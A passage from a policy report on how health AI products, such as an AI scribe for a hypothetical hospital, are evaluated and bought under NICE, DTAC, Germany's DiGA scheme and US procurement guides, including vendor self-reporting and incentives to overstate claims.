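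NHS England published a new version of the form in February 2026 with 25% fewer questions, and told buyers and vendors to stop using the old one by 6 April. The new version leaves out questions that vendors already answer elsewhere, such as in the NHS's data security toolkit or its questionnaire for medical devices. Where these questions were duplicates, buyers have less paperwork and lose no evidence. NHS England also removed a modest check that had caused bottlenecks, the rule that the clinical safety officer named on the form must have taken NHS training.

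DTAC mostly collects evidence of compliance. The clinical safety section comes closest to evidence of safety, because it draws on DCB0129, an NHS standard for how manufacturers of health IT manage clinical risk (a companion standard, DCB0160, covers the organisation that deploys the product). A manufacturer has to identify what could go wrong and record what it has done about it. Fernhill's vendor could list an omitted allergy as a hazard, name the doctor's review of each draft as the safeguard, and complete the section without measuring how often its scribe omits an allergy.

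NHS England tells hospitals to accept the standard version of the form without rewriting it, and to put any further requirements in a supplementary request that does not duplicate it. A hospital could use that request to require a test like Fernhill's on 500 recorded consultations.

### From voluntary standards to funded recommendations

NICE also appraises individual products, which could matter more to vendors than the framework does. For medicines, a favourable technology appraisal leads to NHS funding across the country. In autumn 2025, *Accelerating innovation*, by NICE programme director Sarah Byron, set out a plan to extend these appraisals, with the same legal standing, to digital products, devices and diagnostics from April 2026. The NHS would pay for the products NICE recommended and make them available throughout the service.

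Under the plan, medical devices would also no longer have to save money to be recommended, so a product that cost more but did enough good could qualify. NICE planned to start with a few products that met urgent needs and add more in later years. It would also keep assessing products already in wide use, to tell buyers which offered the best value.

A vendor can ignore a voluntary framework if its customers do, but a recommendation that brings national funding gives it a strong reason to produce good evidence. However, the appraisals can only affect the products that NICE selects, and NICE uses them to judge whether a product is worth its price. NICE might find scribes excellent value because they save time, but it would need a separate count of errors to show how safe the notes were.

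### Germany pays for apps that pass a trial

Germany has tied payment for digital health applications (DiGA) to evidence since 2020. A patient's statutory health insurer pays for a DiGA if a doctor or psychotherapist prescribes it or if the insurer approves the patient's direct application. By the end of 2025, patients had activated about 1.6 million prescriptions and approvals at a cost of roughly €400 million, according to the insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026).

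The manufacturer applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) to get onto the list, and BfArM has three months to decide. It first checks basic requirements such as safety, data protection and information security, and only then assesses whether the app has a positive effect on care (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025, *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany*). This effect can be a medical benefit or an improvement in how patients get or manage their care.

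An app that meets the basic requirements but has not yet proved its benefit can join the list provisionally. The manufacturer then has 12 months to supply the proof, or 24 with an extension, while insurers pay for the app. Apps in the higher-risk device class IIb must prove their benefit before they are listed.

The outcomes up to the end of 2025 were as follows.

| Route onto the list | Apps | Position at the end of 2025 |
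|---|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 | All still listed |
| Provisional | 34 | Made permanent |
| Provisional | 10 | Still on trial |
| Provisional | 16 | Removed |
| Total | 74 | 58 listed, 48 of them permanently |

Of the 50 provisional apps whose trial period had ended, 34 (68%) became permanent and 16 came off the list. About a fifth of the 34 stayed on the list only for a narrower range of uses than before. The list has since grown slightly, and *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), a press item on Mittelstand Cafe, reported 62 apps in October 2026, 50 of them permanent.

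Buyers do enforce this purchasing requirement. GKV-Spitzenverband attributes the 16 removals to a failure to prove any benefit. BVMed, which represents medical device manufacturers, calls GKV-Spitzenverband's conclusions one-sided and asks whether opaque or very demanding requirements played a part. Even if BVMed is right, the products were removed because vendors lacked evidence that satisfied the regulator.

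The prospect of payment also seems to have affected the evidence vendors produce. The rules accept several kinds of comparative study, but the makers of permanently listed apps have consistently submitted randomised controlled trials, according to BfArM's president, Karl Broich, in a foreword to the manufacturers' annual report (Meskendahl and Bachmann, *DiGA-Report 2025*, 2026). No English rule requires tier A or tier B vendors to do anything comparable.

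Many of those trials have weaknesses. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 publications. One of these covered 39 randomised trials, of which 29 had no blinding or did not report any, so patients probably knew whether they had the app. Of 36 studies, 22 compared the app with a waiting list. Patients on a waiting list know they are not yet being treated, and most of the trials relied on patients' own reports of how they felt, so some of the measured benefit could be a placebo effect. In some trials, up to 60% of participants dropped out. The review's search ended in December 2024, so it may miss improvements in the latest trials, and only one reviewer did the screening.

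Trials like these are also weak evidence of safety. If 150 people use an app in a trial and none comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 2%, by the same rule that limited Fernhill's test. For evidence about rarer harms, the scheme relies largely on the app's CE mark, which shows that it meets European device law.

Buying an app before its benefit is proven can be expensive. Manufacturers can set any price for the first year, and GKV-Spitzenverband puts the average at €544 for about three months' use, compared with €227 for prices it has negotiated. The lower price applies from the thirteenth month, but if an app is still on trial then, insurers keep paying the higher price and claim the difference back later. They had advanced €63 million this way by the end of 2025, and some manufacturers have gone bankrupt before repaying. Legal disputes have kept a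 few apps on trial beyond the 24-month limit. The insurers, who have a financial interest because they pay for the apps, want to abolish provisional listing. In August 2026, AOK-Bundesverband, which represents one large group of insurers, also called for stricter proof of benefit and an end to free pricing (*Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, 2026).

### Paying for results

Germany is now trying to link payment to how apps perform after listing. Since July 2026 manufacturers have had to record how long and how often patients use each app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that patients need not answer the questionnaires on satisfaction and health. People who gave up on an app seem less likely to answer, which would make the results look too favourable. Manufacturers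 must send the first data to BfArM by 15 April 2027, and BfArM will publish the results. Germany's health ministry hopes that this will make apps compete on quality.

The law also requires part of the price to depend on success. GKV-Spitzenverband says this requirement starts on 1 January 2026, while the manufacturers' association says it applies only from 2027. The new measurements could hardly affect prices before the first data arrive. Insurers and manufacturers both object that the system creates a lot of bureaucracy and that they will learn little from it.

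Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026) reports a draft amendment that, from January 2027, would cut an app's price by the percentage of users who stop using it within 28 days. If 20% of users stopped using a €227 app in that time, the manufacturer would receive €181.60. Manufacturers object that some patients stop because they have already reached their goal or have gone into hospital. The measure would also reward anything that keeps people using an app, and frequent reminders might do that as effectively as better treatment.

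### The same scribe under three schemes

If Fernhill were in England, the vendor would probably say that its scribe is meant to save doctors' time, which would put the scribe in NICE's tier A. The scribe would then need a successful pilot and a plan for tracking changes, but no study of effectiveness.

There is a good case for putting a scribe in tier C. The scribe records what a patient said and passes it to clinicians, who may later prescribe from the note. This resembles NICE's description of products that inform care, and NICE does not allow products that influence treatment in tier A. In the version Unsworth and colleagues describe, a product that fits several categories belongs in the highest-risk one. Tier C also fits the danger better, since an allergy left out of the note harms a patient through a later decision. If the scribe also suggested diagnoses, it would clearly belong in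 tier C, among the products that drive care.

DTAC would apply regardless of which tier the hospital chose. NHS England says ambient voice technologies may also have to meet requirements that are not in the form.

The German scheme would not cover the scribe, which helps a doctor to write, because a DiGA helps patients to detect, monitor, treat or relieve an illness. A German hospital would have to find both the money and the evidence for a scribe elsewhere.

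| Scheme | Does it cover the scribe? | What the vendor would have to show | Would the buyer learn how often it omits allergies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, tier A | Yes, if its purpose is to save time | A successful pilot and a plan for changes | Only if the pilot site counted |
| NICE, tier C | Yes, if the note informs care | The same, plus an evaluation of its usefulness or accuracy | Only if the evaluation measured omissions |
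| DTAC | Yes | A completed form with safety and security documents | Probably not, though the hazard should be listed |
| DiGA | No | Nothing | No |

One sentence that the vendor wrote about its own product could determine which of the two NICE tiers applies. A buyer that wants the stricter evidence should therefore make its own classification before it asks for tenders.

### The objection that models change

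Bahadori, Buckle and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Digital Health Technologies*, argue that NICE's framework suits products that don't change. An AI product may change with each update, so a two-year trial may produce evidence about a version nobody uses any more. Their example is KardiaMobile, a portable heart monitor that uses AI. They say it was difficult to test the device with traditional trial methods and to produce economic evidence that NICE would accept. They add that the cost of large trials burdens small companies most.

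The paper proposes evaluating products in modules, with an early review of preliminary data and further reviews as data from real use come in. It also proposes a "sandbox", a controlled setting where vendors can test and refine products with patients and clinicians. The paper is a viewpoint with no new data, so it does not show how often the framework has delayed or rejected a good product.

Part of the objection is out of date. Bahadori and colleagues write that the framework makes too little use of real-world evidence and does not support models that keep learning. Since 2022, standard 15 has called for real-world evidence in every tier, and standard 16 has called for a plan to track changes. The paper discusses neither standard.

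Standard 16 only partly solves this, though. NICE calls for a new evaluation when a product's intended purpose changes, or when new functions move it to another class. If Fernhill's vendor replaced the language model behind its scribe, the purpose would still be to draft notes, so the errors could change completely without triggering a new evaluation unless the plan agreed between the hospital and the vendor provided for one. DTAC is stricter, because the manufacturer must keep a form for each version and the buyer should reassess whatever an upgrade changes. But the buyer has to know there is a new version, and the vendors whose scribes Fox and colleagues audited supplied no version identifiers. In Germany, according to BIOPRO's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung (DiGAV)* (2026), the rules for listing apps also govern changes to listed apps.

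How a product changes also matters. A model that learns continuously from patients keeps changing during and after any test. A scribe may instead change only when the developer releases a new model or the vendor edits the model's instructions. A hospital can test each new version before using it if the contract gives it notice and time. For such scribes, a short test that the hospital can repeat would be more useful than a long trial it can run only once.

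The German figures give some idea of the possible downside of modular evaluation. Provisional listing already admits products on early data and requires the rest later, and about a third of the apps that finished the process were removed from the list after insurers had paid for them. Perhaps that is acceptable because the other two thirds reach patients sooner. But the risk would be greater for a product that could injure someone, and Germany does not allow provisional listing for class IIb devices.

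### Language models

None of these schemes specifies how a general-purpose language model must behave. NICE's standards mention machine learning and adaptive algorithms, but they contain no rule about inventing facts, refusing a dangerous request or admitting uncertainty. The closest rule is standard 7, which says that a product's health information should be accurate and that experts should review it at set intervals, such as every year. Experts can review a library of articles this way, but a language model writes new text for each user, so they have nothing to review in advance. The standard also exempts products in tier A, which is the classification a scribe vendor would prefer.

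DTAC excludes software sold for a general purpose that happens to be used in health care. NHS England's examples are personnel and finance systems, but the wording seems to exclude a general chatbot too, even if doctors use it to summarise patients' records. DTAC does cover an AI scribe built on the same model, but the scribe's vendor fills in the form, not the model's developer, which sells no health product.

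The gap exists because the schemes judge a product by evidence that it serves its purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test. NICE also has to cover everything from mood diaries to stroke software, so it can tell buyers what type of study to ask for but could hardly set an error limit for each product. A hospital that wants an AI scribe to record every stated allergy still has to write that condition itself, choose the error limit and decide how to count errors.

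## How hospitals choose and buy AI

The argument's second premise is that a hospital that has written a safety condition still has to find out which products meet it. Little research shows how well hospitals do this. A British research team reviewed 114 studies of AI in radiology and found none on procurement. The team then followed a large purchase as it happened.

In 2023, NHS England launched the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into hospitals. The money went to 12 imaging networks (regional bodies that coordinate scanning), covering 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the NHS organisations that run hospitals. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten of the networks chose their software. The researchers held 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings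 and other activities, and analysed 166 documents, including specifications and summaries of the scores. Of the two networks not covered, one had joined late and the other was struggling to introduce its software, so the findings may make the programme look smoother than it was.

Chest software should be easier to judge than an AI scribe. A later CT scan can often show whether the software was right about a shadow on the lung, but checking a scribe's note means listening to the consultation again. The networks also had national funding and regular help from NHS England. A hospital buying alone, like Fernhill, would probably find it harder to tell good products from bad ones.

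### The approved list

NHS organisations make most of their purchases through framework agreements. The host of a framework approves suppliers that meet minimum criteria and sets the terms on which hospitals can later buy from them. *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* (Evans, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports that about £25 billion of the £30 billion the NHS spends each year on outside products and services goes through frameworks. More than 1,200 frameworks existed before the NHS began to consolidate them under 20 accredited hosts.

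Frameworks differ in how often they admit new suppliers. Some accept applications only at the start and then run for several years, while others reopen periodically or take applications almost continuously. A closed framework can exclude a company founded after applications close, which matters more for AI than for basic supplies such as bandages. Frameworks that admit suppliers after the start cost the host more to run.

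Suppliers had to be on the AI Diagnostic Fund's national framework before they could bid. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), the same project's fuller report, lists the evidence they submitted, which covered cybersecurity, compliance with the medical devices regulator's rules, the capacity to install the product at several sites, and cost. The framework spared each network from checking the same certificates, but the networks still had to work out which product read X-rays best.

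Hospitals still ask vendors for information they already supplied for advance approval. Evans and colleagues based their account on a workshop of vendors, clinicians, regulators and procurement staff, so it reports participants' experience and contains no measurements. Participants said that hospitals alter the national forms to suit their own risk tolerance but do not share the changes because they fear looking like outliers. Vendors therefore answer many slightly different questionnaires. Some refuse to answer questions they consider commercially sensitive. Buyers may see this as evasion, since they cannot easily tell whether a vendor is protecting a trade secret or hiding a poor result.

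### Reading the tenders

Each network received four to nine tenders, with a mean of 6.6. Panels of radiologists, radiographers, other clinicians and IT specialists scored them individually, then met to agree on a result. Some panels judged only the documents, while others also invited suppliers to present their products.

Some panel members told Ramsay and colleagues that they lacked confidence in their knowledge of AI and in their ability to tell the tenders apart. Several said that suppliers had sent too much supporting material, some of it too technical, which made it easier to miss an important detail. Some networks responded by having each member read only the parts in their own field. This makes the reading manageable, but an IT manager who skips the clinical section will not notice if it contradicts the technical one.

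The tenders also contained little about the hospitals that would use the software. Suppliers sent diagrams of how their product would connect to a hospital's systems, but the diagrams did not match the systems described in the specification. Panel members thought a demonstration on their own imaging systems would have helped.

Part of the difficulty was deciding what to ask vendors. NHS England supplied a template for the specification, and the more experienced networks shared their own specifications. One radiologist recalled, "we thought we were being very specific, but even then we learnt a lot". Another expected the choice to get harder as more companies offered products with similar results: "It's going to be extremely difficult to pick which one's best."

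Yet only two of the sixteen suppliers that bid across the ten networks won. Six networks chose one, three chose the other, and the tenth was still buying when the researchers counted. Nine panels would be very unlikely to settle on the same two companies by chance, so they must have been responding to something the two had in common.

That could reflect better software, but it could also reflect better tender-writing, a stronger reputation or more experience with the NHS. Networks that borrowed one another's questions would also tend to make the same choice. In some places clinicians already had a relationship with a supplier and preferred to stay with it, though Ramsay and colleagues credit independent scoring with limiting the influence of such preferences. Testing all the bidders' software on the same set of X-rays would help to separate these explanations, but the evaluation describes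 no such test during selection.

Clinicians' time is another constraint. For *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 people connected with hospitals in Denmark, Germany, Poland and Sweden. Hospitals sometimes left clinicians out of the early stages of procurement to protect their time, and interviewees blamed this for products that failed to meet everyday needs. One company director said that when he invited physicians to discuss a product, he tended to get department heads and researchers, but he also needed emergency room doctors.

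Interviewees often found the purchasing process hard to follow, even when they had taken part in it. If staff cannot reconstruct how they chose a product, their hospital will struggle to learn from a bad choice. The formal analysis used only the 16 interviews and group discussions from the German site, so the findings may fit German hospitals best, although the other sites checked them against their own interviews and discussions.

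### What the scores rewarded

The networks set their own weights for each criterion, and Ramsay and colleagues report how the winning suppliers ranked.

| Criterion | Networks using it | Weight in the total score | Winning suppliers' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 10 | 40–80% | First to third |
| Price | 10 | 20–50% | First to seventh |
| Social value | 6 | 10% | First, where reported |
| Cultural fit | 5 | 10% | First to fifth |
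| Sustainability | 1 | 10% | First |

In most networks, the winner ranked first on quality but lower on price, which suggests that public buyers don't always take the cheapest bid. The quality score was the panel's opinion of a tender that covered many things, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the software made few errors.

Weights also determine how much a difference in safety counts against a difference in price. Suppose Fernhill gives 60 points for quality, 30 for price and 10 for social value, and that 10 of the quality points depend on how well the scribe records allergies. One scribe scores 9 out of 10 on allergies and costs $3,000 per clinician. A second scores 4 and costs $2,500. Fernhill gives the cheapest bid all 30 points for price and reduces the others in proportion, so the more expensive scribe gets 30 × 2,500 ÷ 3,000, or 25. If the two are otherwise equal, they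 tie, because the $500 difference in price offsets the second scribe's much worse score on allergies. If the second scribe were slightly cheaper, it would win.

Every network had to consider equity, including whether the product might widen health inequalities. Interviewees said this generally did not change the choice, and some called it "box-ticking". A charitable explanation is that the supplier with the best product may also have had the best answers on equity. The table is consistent with this, since the winner ranked first on social value in every network that reported the ranking.

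But equity can also involve safety behaviour. If software misses more cancers in women than in men, a buyer will not learn this from the supplier's written commitment to fairness. The buyer needs accuracy figures for each group, preferably from its own patients. The networks found such figures hard to produce even after choosing their software. They lacked the resources to measure inequalities and were unsure how to assess performance in patients who also had conditions such as chronic lung disease or obesity.

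### Delays and legal challenges

NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the software in December. The three networks the researchers studied in depth signed in March, May and September 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the software, and by June 2025, 43 were.

Suppliers that had lost caused some of the delay. All the networks heard from such suppliers, some of which only wanted advice for their next bid, while others disputed the decision, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. One radiologist described the challenges as the longest part of the process. Several network representatives had never experienced this before and suspected that the AI market was more commercial than the ones they knew.

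The prospect of a challenge could influence what buyers ask for. A panel can easily defend rejecting a bidder that lacks a certificate, but a rejection based on doubts about a product's accuracy is easier to dispute. Cautious buyers may therefore prefer to ask for paperwork. A measured test would also be easy to defend if the buyer had published the method and the pass mark in advance, as Fernhill could with its 500 recordings.

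The networks' structure added to the delay. A network could choose the software but could not sign contracts for its trusts. In some networks, one trust led the contracting and the rest agreed to adopt the result, while in others each trust arranged its own contract. The trusts then ran separate safety and data-protection approvals, and many would not or could not process forms that did not follow their own template. One radiologist complained that the safety approval went through several committees and that "there's no change to actually what we're doing".

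### Testing after the choice

The trusts learned much more about the software after they had chosen it. They ran stored scans through it to see whether it worked with their systems. Some also ran it on new scans in "shadow mode", much like the silent trial that NICE suggests. They made these checks while preparing to use the software, after the networks had signed the contracts.

This order weakens the buyer's position. A hospital that finds a fault before choosing can turn to the next bidder. After signing, it can do only what the contract allows, and it has already gone through months of approvals. One network lead also worried that a slow installation could use up a two-year contract. A trust in that position has a reason to accept software that performs slightly worse than it hoped.

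*Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025), a review of the safety problems that AI can introduce into health care, lists two that arise in procurement. One is that nobody establishes whether the algorithm is valid at the site that will use it. The other is a mismatch between what the AI can do and the setting where the hospital uses it. Hospitals can use stored scans to check validity before or after a purchase. A mismatch with the setting is harder to find without trying the product in a real clinic.

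Trying out the bidders' systems before choosing one, or requiring an acceptance test before the first payment, would help Fernhill avoid this problem. A trial would take more of its clinicians' time, and the vendor would have to agree to an acceptance test.

### What the buyers found out in use

NHS England tried to make the trusts measure results. It released the money only to networks that supplied data on how their services ran before they introduced the AI, and it required further data at intervals afterwards. Seven of the ten networks had difficulty supplying the first set of data quickly. They often had to combine records from separate systems, and many lacked an analyst to do it.

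Enforcing a safety condition would require some of the missing figures. Ramsay and colleagues note that trusts probably do not record how many images the software fails to interpret, though the supplier may know. Disagreements between the software and the human reader are also difficult to capture, though they would be among the most useful cases to follow up. A trust that wanted to enforce a limit on either would have to start keeping its own records first or rely on the supplier's count.

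In the project's second phase, researchers studied the software in use. They said in a Nuffield Trust interview, *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), that where they could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer. The other 10% or so stayed in the ordinary queue. Some trusts followed up more patients and others fewer, and the researchers could not say why. Overall costs fell, but patients' health improved only negligibly.

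Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the researchers, was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the software's impact. The ability to monitor seemingly played no part in which sites received money. One trust had to stop using its product because the supplier went bankrupt. A panel that scores only the software can miss the risk that a supplier will fail.

One of the functions that the networks had bought was moving urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, which eight of the ten had wanted. A randomised trial, LungIMPACT, then compared this with the usual order, using 93,326 X-rays at five English trusts. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, while referral rates, the start of treatment and the stage of the cancers were similar in both groups.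 UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, says the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly.

In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) advise against using AI prioritization for X-rays requested by GPs. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said "the bottleneck isn't the reporting". Patients still had to wait for a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. The trial did not change those later steps, so it does not show whether faster reports would help a hospital that could act on them. It also provides no evidence against the software's other uses, such as pointing out an abnormality that a tired reader might miss.

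The networks could not have known this result when they bought the software, but it shows that a panel can choose a product that works exactly as promised in the tender and still get little of the benefit it wanted. The software did speed up reporting, and the mistake would have been to assume that reporting caused the delay.

The trial also shows how much work it takes to check an AI product's answers. The software and the radiologists' reports disagreed on 28,261 of the X-rays, or 30%. Expert reviewers found something that needed action in 6,750 of those. Few hospitals could arrange expert reviews on that scale, so most would have to check only a sample.

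Less than three months after the trial was published, the government promised £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). The money is part of the AI Diagnostic Fund, according to the official announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. The government expects faster analysis of X-rays to help more patients start treatment within 62 days of a GP's referral. The trial gives little reason to expect that from prioritisation alone. Trusts that have not yet bought a tool could still use the result, for example by asking bidders for evidence about the rest of the patient's route to treatment.

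### What American hospitals are told to ask

The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a coalition of US health organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. In April 2026, its cybersecurity group published a guide to buying AI, the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide*. It covers a product's whole life, from the decision to look for one to its retirement, and includes template contract terms. The contributors came from hospitals and insurers, but also from companies that sell to hospitals, such as Philips and Boston Scientific.

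The guide starts before any vendor is involved. The hospital should describe the problem, consider whether something simpler than AI would solve it, and decide how it will recognise success. It should then place the product in one of four classes according to the harm that a failure could do:

- Low: a failure would not affect patient care, and users would easily spot errors. Email autocomplete is an example.
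- Medium: the AI supports a decision, but people review everything it produces and can overrule it.
- High: the AI strongly influences important decisions, and an error could affect several patients. The guide's examples include automated recommendations on drug doses.
- Critical: a failure could kill someone or disable the organisation, as with an AI-controlled ventilator.

The medium-impact class assumes that reviewers catch errors. A scribe seems to fit because a clinician signs every note, but the Davis physicians left some notes unedited. A model update that made the scribe omit allergies from notes would also affect many patients at once, which fits the high class better. As with NICE's tiers, much depends on who classifies the product. Here the hospital does, and a higher class means more work for its own staff.

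Once it has a vendor in mind, the hospital should ask where the training data came from, how the vendor has reduced bias and how the product is secured. It should ask for records of the vendor's own testing, try the product in a separate test environment and validate it again after updates. The guide's list of questions for vendors is about 15 pages long. Most of them would be sensible for Fernhill, but the English purchase suggests that some of the answers would be hard to use.

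| What the guide wants a hospital to establish | What happened in the English purchase |
|---|---|
| Whether the problem needs AI at all | The fund paid for AI, so the networks began with the solution |
| How much control people keep | The rule was clear: staff read each scan before looking at the AI's reading |
| Where the data came from and how the vendor reduced bias | Some panel members doubted their knowledge of AI, and equity rarely changed the choice |
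| Whether the product works in the hospital's own systems | The tenders said little about local systems, and trusts tested the product after the choice |
| How the hospital will recognise success | Many trusts lacked the data to measure it |

The guide's first step might have helped the English buyers most. If a network had traced where its patients waited, it might have found that the delay came after the report. In the Nuffield Trust interview, Angus Ramsay, who led the English evaluation, similarly advises service leaders to start with the problem and make sure that the AI suits it, but a grant that can only be spent on AI discourages this approach.

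More questions will not necessarily help a panel already short of time. A vendor can answer 15 pages of questions with several hundred pages of attachments, and the English panels found that the volume of material hid important details. A short list of questions that require numbers would be easier to use. Fernhill could ask how many allergies the scribe omitted, in how many consultations, which version was tested and who counted the omissions. A vendor that has never measured omissions would have to say so or leave the answer blank.

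### Whether small hospitals can do this

Many hospitals don't test the AI they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of deteriorating. Of those hospitals, 61% said they had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% said they had checked for bias. Hospitals may test more now, but the figures are self-reported, and a hospital could have counted a brief check as an evaluation.

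Hospitals with high operating margins and those that belonged to larger systems were more likely to test their models. The study also found that 79% of the hospitals using models had some from the company that supplied their patient-record system, and hospitals may have acquired these without a tender. Poorer hospitals, which are less likely to test their models, may therefore also have had little chance to choose between them.

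The objection that small hospitals cannot do this work rests partly on cost. Suppose a clinician who costs $150 an hour takes 20 minutes to check one draft note against its recording. Testing one scribe on 500 recordings would then cost $25,000, and testing seven bidders would cost $175,000. For Fernhill, that would equal 19% of the first year's contract. A hospital with 30 clinicians would pay about $90,000 a year for a scribe, so the test would cost nearly twice as much as a year of the product.

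A hospital can save money by testing fewer bidders, but it would save more by sharing the tests with other hospitals. If fourteen hospitals split the cost of testing all seven scribes, each would pay $12,500. They could also pool recordings from different clinics, which would cover more accents and types of consultation than any one hospital could. The Health Sector Coordinating Council instead offers small and rural hospitals a minimum set of questions. This reduces the work, but an omitted allergy is as likely to harm a patient at a small hospital as at any other.

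Under the AI Diagnostic Fund, each network bought for several trusts, and the networks met every week and exchanged documents. People involved said this helped, but some panel members still could not tell the tenders apart with confidence. The panels shared the work of reading tenders but did not share a test of the products, and hospitals that pool only their paperwork will know little more about what an AI scribe leaves out than a single hospital does.

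Some of the work also has to be done locally. The trusts used different imaging systems, so installers often had to repeat the integration at each one. A network that had already standardised its systems avoided this. Fernhill would have to check the scribe in its own noisy clinics, with its own note template and microphones, even if another hospital had tested the product. A check of 50 consultations would cost about $2,500 on the assumptions above. It could expose a serious local fault, but even if it found no omissions, the true omission rate could still be about 6%.

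Ramsay and colleagues think buying nationally could be useful because networks would then have more time to help trusts install the software. England has also begun to share the work of monitoring. According to NICE, the health department has been piloting a platform in two networks that runs imaging AI from several companies and includes a way to monitor how the models perform in use. A small trust could benefit from this monitoring without employing its own analyst.

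Central buying can spread a product. In 2022 the NHS set up a framework for buying AI that helps interpret brain scans after a stroke, and central funds paid for the contracts. Evans and colleagues report that all 107 stroke centres in England took it up. This shows that hospitals will accept a product that someone else pays for, but not that the product is good. A mistake in an assessment can reach more patients when a larger group of hospitals relies on it. A group that settles on one or two suppliers is also more exposed if one goes bankrupt.

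Participants in the workshop that Evans and colleagues describe proposed a cheaper form of sharing, in which frameworks would hold each vendor's clinical evidence, data-protection assessments and model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits). Hospitals could consult one file instead of sending out dozens of questionnaires. This would save the most time for the hospitals with the fewest staff. But unless someone tested the products, the file would contain only what the vendors chose to report.

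## What vendors report about themselves, and how claims are gamed

The argument's third premise is that a vendor gains more by meeting a safety condition than by pretending to meet it. Pretending is easiest when the buyer relies on the vendor's own account. Leapfrog's near-perfect self-reported scores suggest that this is a problem among hospitals. For AI vendors, the most direct evidence comes from a form that many American cities and counties use.

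### The AI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 US public-sector organisations, publishes the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open-ended questions that an agency can ask a vendor before buying. The coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable registry, so filling one out can also bring a vendor customers. The coalition's reviewers mostly check that a form is complete and leave each government to judge the answers.

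*Disclosure or Marketing?* scored 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two reviewers rated each form on a three-point scale, from minimal to substantive disclosure, and settled disagreements by discussion. The paper also draws on interviews with nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public agencies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Of the 39, 16 got full marks for describing intended use and its limits. But 22 got the lowest mark for describing training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Another ten named the type of data but rarely said where it came from. A permit-checking tool, for instance, was trained on the files of unnamed municipalities.

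More than half of the vendors (21) gave no performance results. Of those, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Vendors that did give numbers usually described the test data only as internal or proprietary, and none had used a public dataset, so an agency could not repeat a test or compare two products. Some answered the question about performance with a business result. One reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time, which is useful to know but doesn't show how many of the reports were wrong.

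The reviewers scored how much vendors disclosed but did not check whether it was true. Because the reviewers were experts, a procurement officer might have learned even less from the same answers. These vendors had chosen to join a disclosure scheme, so the sample probably makes the market look more open than it is.

### Why vendors hold back

In the interviews, vendors said public-records laws made them cautious, because a competitor could ask the agency for whatever they had written. One vendor said of its methods, "that's our edge". Small firms without lawyers worried most about legal exposure.

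These are good reasons not to disclose how a product works, but weaker reasons to withhold an error rate, which would do little to help a competitor copy the product. However, the first vendor to publish an error rate looks worse than rivals that publish nothing. A buyer can remove that disadvantage by requiring the same figure from every bidder. The buyer could also promise to keep the figure confidential, but then no other customer or researcher could check it.

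Buyers are partly responsible too. One city finance specialist said in an interview that they did not want technical detail and only cared how the product solved the problem. A vendor that hears this from customers will reasonably write a sales document.

The researchers argue that the forms are still useful for starting a conversation. One vendor wrote that it manages algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official can now ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the system, although the statement itself proves nothing about bias. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. A vendor said sharing more had brought it better opportunities with state and local governments.

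This evidence consists of participants' impressions, and nobody has tested whether such conversations lead agencies to buy safer products. The conversations also require an official with the time and knowledge to ask a follow-up question. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the forms alone, and they advise agencies to combine the forms with audits, pilots or tests.

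### When overstating pays

Suppose a vendor is deciding whether to exaggerate. Let G be what it gains from the exaggeration, L what it loses if someone catches it, and p the chance that someone does. Exaggerating pays unless

p × L ≥ G

This shortens the earlier comparison between complying and pretending, and L now includes lost sales. Suppose a scribe vendor would gain $400,000 by falsely telling Fernhill that its scribe never omits a stated allergy, and its contract caps its losses at $500,000. Honesty is then the better choice only if p is at least 80% (400,000 ÷ 500,000).

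| Most the vendor can lose | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | No chance is high enough |
| $500,000 | 80% |
| $1 million | 40% |
| $4 million | 10% |

With a cap of $300,000, the vendor would come out ahead even if the hospital caught it every time.

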